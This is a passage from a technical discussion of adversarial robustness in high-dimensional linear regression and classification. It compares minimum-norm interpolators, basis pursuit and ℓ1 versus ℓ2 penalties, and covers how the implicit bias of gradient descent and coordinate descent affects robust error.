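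The table compares the estimators for d = 8,000, n = 1,000 and Euclidean attacks with ε = 0.4. In the sparse case, θ* has 10 nonzero entries. In the dense case, its entries are drawn from a Gaussian distribution and scaled so that θ* has length 1. The dense figures for basis pursuit come from the limit of large d and n.

| Model | Standard risk, sparse θ* | Robust risk, sparse θ* | Standard risk, dense θ* | Robust risk, dense θ* |
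|---|---|---|---|---|
| smallest Euclidean norm | 0.875 | 1.090 | 0.875 | 1.090 |
| ridge, λ = 57 | 0.972 | 0.999 | 0.972 | 0.999 |
| smallest ℓ1 norm | 0 | 0 | 1.19 | 1.71 |
| zero predictor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The minimum-norm interpolator has the same risk whether the truth is sparse or dense. Chinot, Löffler and van de Geer (2020), in *On the robustness of minimum norm interpolators and regularized empirical risk minimizers*, note that it cannot adapt to sparsity because the Euclidean norm favours no direction.

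Basis pursuit does very badly when θ* is dense. It fits every example, but it puts all its weight on about 1,000 of the 8,000 features and makes those weights too large. Like the minimum-norm interpolator, it recovers an eighth of θ*, but its component orthogonal to θ* has about four times the squared length.

Label noise also changes the result. Chinot and colleagues prove that for sparse θ* and enough features, the error of basis pursuit is on the order of the noise level, even if an adversary chooses the label errors. With random noise of variance 0.2 and 10 nonzero entries, the exact fit has a standard risk of about 0.11 and a robust risk of about 0.20. An ℓ1 penalty tuned for the standard risk lowers these to about 0.02 and 0.03. So choosing a better norm doesn't remove the harm of fitting noisy labels, consistent with Peng and Yang's lower bound for every interpolator.

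In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) show that a consistent attack can change the predicted label of an input x exactly when |⟨θ, x⟩| ≤ εd. Here d is the distance from the learned weights θ to the line spanned by θ*, measured in the norm dual to the attacker's (ℓ1 for ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ2 for Euclidean ones), so it is zero when θ is a multiple of θ*. In high dimensions, when inputs are Gaussian and their typical length stays constant as features are added, an attacker with a fixed Euclidean or ℓ∞ budget can fool a typical imperfectly aligned classifier on almost every input. The paper also notes that sparse classifiers can behave differently, because vulnerability depends on the weight placed on features that θ* does not use.

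### Which penalty suits which attack

Basis pursuit can recover θ* because each real-valued label gives an exact equation. Classification labels give only signs, so many directions fit the data even when θ* is sparse, and the choice among them still affects robustness.

Tsilivis and colleagues compare linear classifiers with a limited ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm under ℓ∞ attacks. They start from Awasthi, Frank and Mohri's bound on how far the robust test error can exceed the robust training error. The attack adds a term to this bound that is proportional to ε/√n and to the norm limit. For an ℓ2 limit, the term has an extra factor of √d, because a weight vector with ℓ2 norm 1 can have an ℓ1 norm as large as √d. Earlier papers therefore recommended limiting the ℓ1 norm against ℓ∞ attacks.

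Tsilivis and colleagues point out that the limit must be loose enough to allow the true weights. A dense θ* has an ℓ1 norm about √d times its ℓ2 norm, which cancels the advantage of the ℓ1 limit. The sparsity of the inputs also matters, as the table shows.

| True weights | Inputs | Norm with the smaller bound, no attack | Norm with the smaller bound, stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| sparse | dense | ℓ1 | ℓ1 |
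| sparse | sparse | about equal | ℓ1 |
| dense | dense | ℓ2, slightly | about equal |
| dense | sparse | ℓ2 | ℓ2 |

With 512 features, dense inputs and four nonzero true weights, the ℓ1 bound grows like 10 + 4ε and the ℓ2 bound like 45 + 45ε, up to constants and a shared factor of 1/√n. These are upper bounds on the error, so a smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller error.

### Same training accuracy, different robustness

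Gradient descent favours solutions with a small ℓ2 norm and coordinate descent favours those with a small ℓ1 norm, so an optimizer can favour the wrong norm even without an explicit penalty. Tsilivis and colleagues call the resulting loss of robustness the "price of implicit bias".

The experiments used linear classifiers with 512 features, trained on 64 to 1,024 noiseless examples with both algorithms and several attack budgets. Every budget was below ε*, the largest budget at which some linear classifier still fits all the attacked examples. With dense inputs, both algorithms reached 100% robust accuracy on the training data, so the gap between robust training and test accuracy equals the robust test error.

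When both θ* and the inputs were dense, coordinate descent and gradient descent did about equally well without attacks. Under adversarial training with few examples, coordinate descent's robust test error was more than 20 percentage points lower. Tsilivis and colleagues' bounds had implied little difference here, and they acknowledge that the experiments favoured coordinate descent more than the theory did. When θ* had four nonzero weights on average, coordinate descent was already better without attacks, and its advantage grew under attack. When θ* was dense and the inputs very sparse, gradient descent could do as well or better, even under attack.

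In the dense case, with a training budget of ε*/2, coordinate descent did better than gradient descent on attacked inputs but worse on unperturbed ones.

The difference between the algorithms also disappears at large budgets. At ε*, every classifier that fits the attacked data has a smallest attacked margin of zero, so all of them maximize the margin under any norm. The choice of optimizer therefore matters most at intermediate budgets.

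Another experiment kept gradient descent and changed only how the weights were parameterized. In a diagonal linear network, each weight is u² − v², and gradient descent updates u and v. The network can represent the same linear classifiers as before, but the smallest u² + v² that produces a weight w is |w|, reached when u or v is zero. A small Euclidean norm in u and v thus means a small ℓ1 norm in the weights. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that training converges to a point satisfying the first-order conditions for that ℓ1 problem, though not that it reaches the minimum. In the simulations, this network was also much more robust than the ordinary linear model.

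Changing the step size does not have this effect. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) proves that gradient descent under ℓ∞ attacks converges in direction to the robust max-margin classifier for any constant step size. Li and colleagues' earlier proof needed steps that shrink exponentially with the dimension. The distance from the limiting direction after t steps shrinks as log log t / log t, and the paper gives a two-example dataset where it shrinks no faster. If the limiting formula held exactly on that dataset, the direction would still be about 11 degrees away after 500,000 steps. Many trained classifiers are therefore probably some way from the perfect fit that the theory describes.

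### Exact fitting or the choice among exact fits

One interpretation of the noiseless results is that exact fitting harms robustness. Donhauser and colleagues kept the training method fixed and varied how closely the model fitted the data. In regression, some positive ridge penalty always beat the exact fit that gradient descent, the usual training method, finds.

The other explanation is that the harm comes from which exact fit the training method prefers. Tsilivis and colleagues kept training accuracy at 100% and varied the method, and robustness changed substantially. Basis pursuit is stronger evidence because it fits noiseless data exactly and has zero robust risk, so exact fitting on noiseless data is not always harmful.

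The second reading requires the learner to know something about θ*, such as that it is sparse in the given features. Otherwise, the best rescaled copy of the minimum-norm interpolator outperforms every exact fit on average, so choosing a different interpolator cannot help. A similar problem arises when there are too few examples, even if θ* is sparse, because a small ℓ1 norm then no longer identifies θ*.

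The evidence for classification is less complete. In the setting of Donhauser and colleagues' main experiment, a classifier that maximizes its smallest margin under attack uses some irrelevant features, whether it limits the ℓ1 or the ℓ2 norm. Limiting the ℓ1 norm should reduce the damage, but it does not recover θ* there, although it does in regression.

Tsilivis and colleagues report their linear classifiers only at the end of training and do not compare each optimizer's perfect fit with an early-stopped version of the same run. Their results therefore do not show whether coordinate descent would also benefit from stopping early. Their small MNIST networks give a hint, since sign descent showed no robust overfitting while gradient descent did. But in convolutional networks, gradient descent was more robust than sign descent, and the difference was again larger with fewer examples and stronger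 attacks. No theory yet predicts which optimizer's perfect fit will be more robust in such networks.
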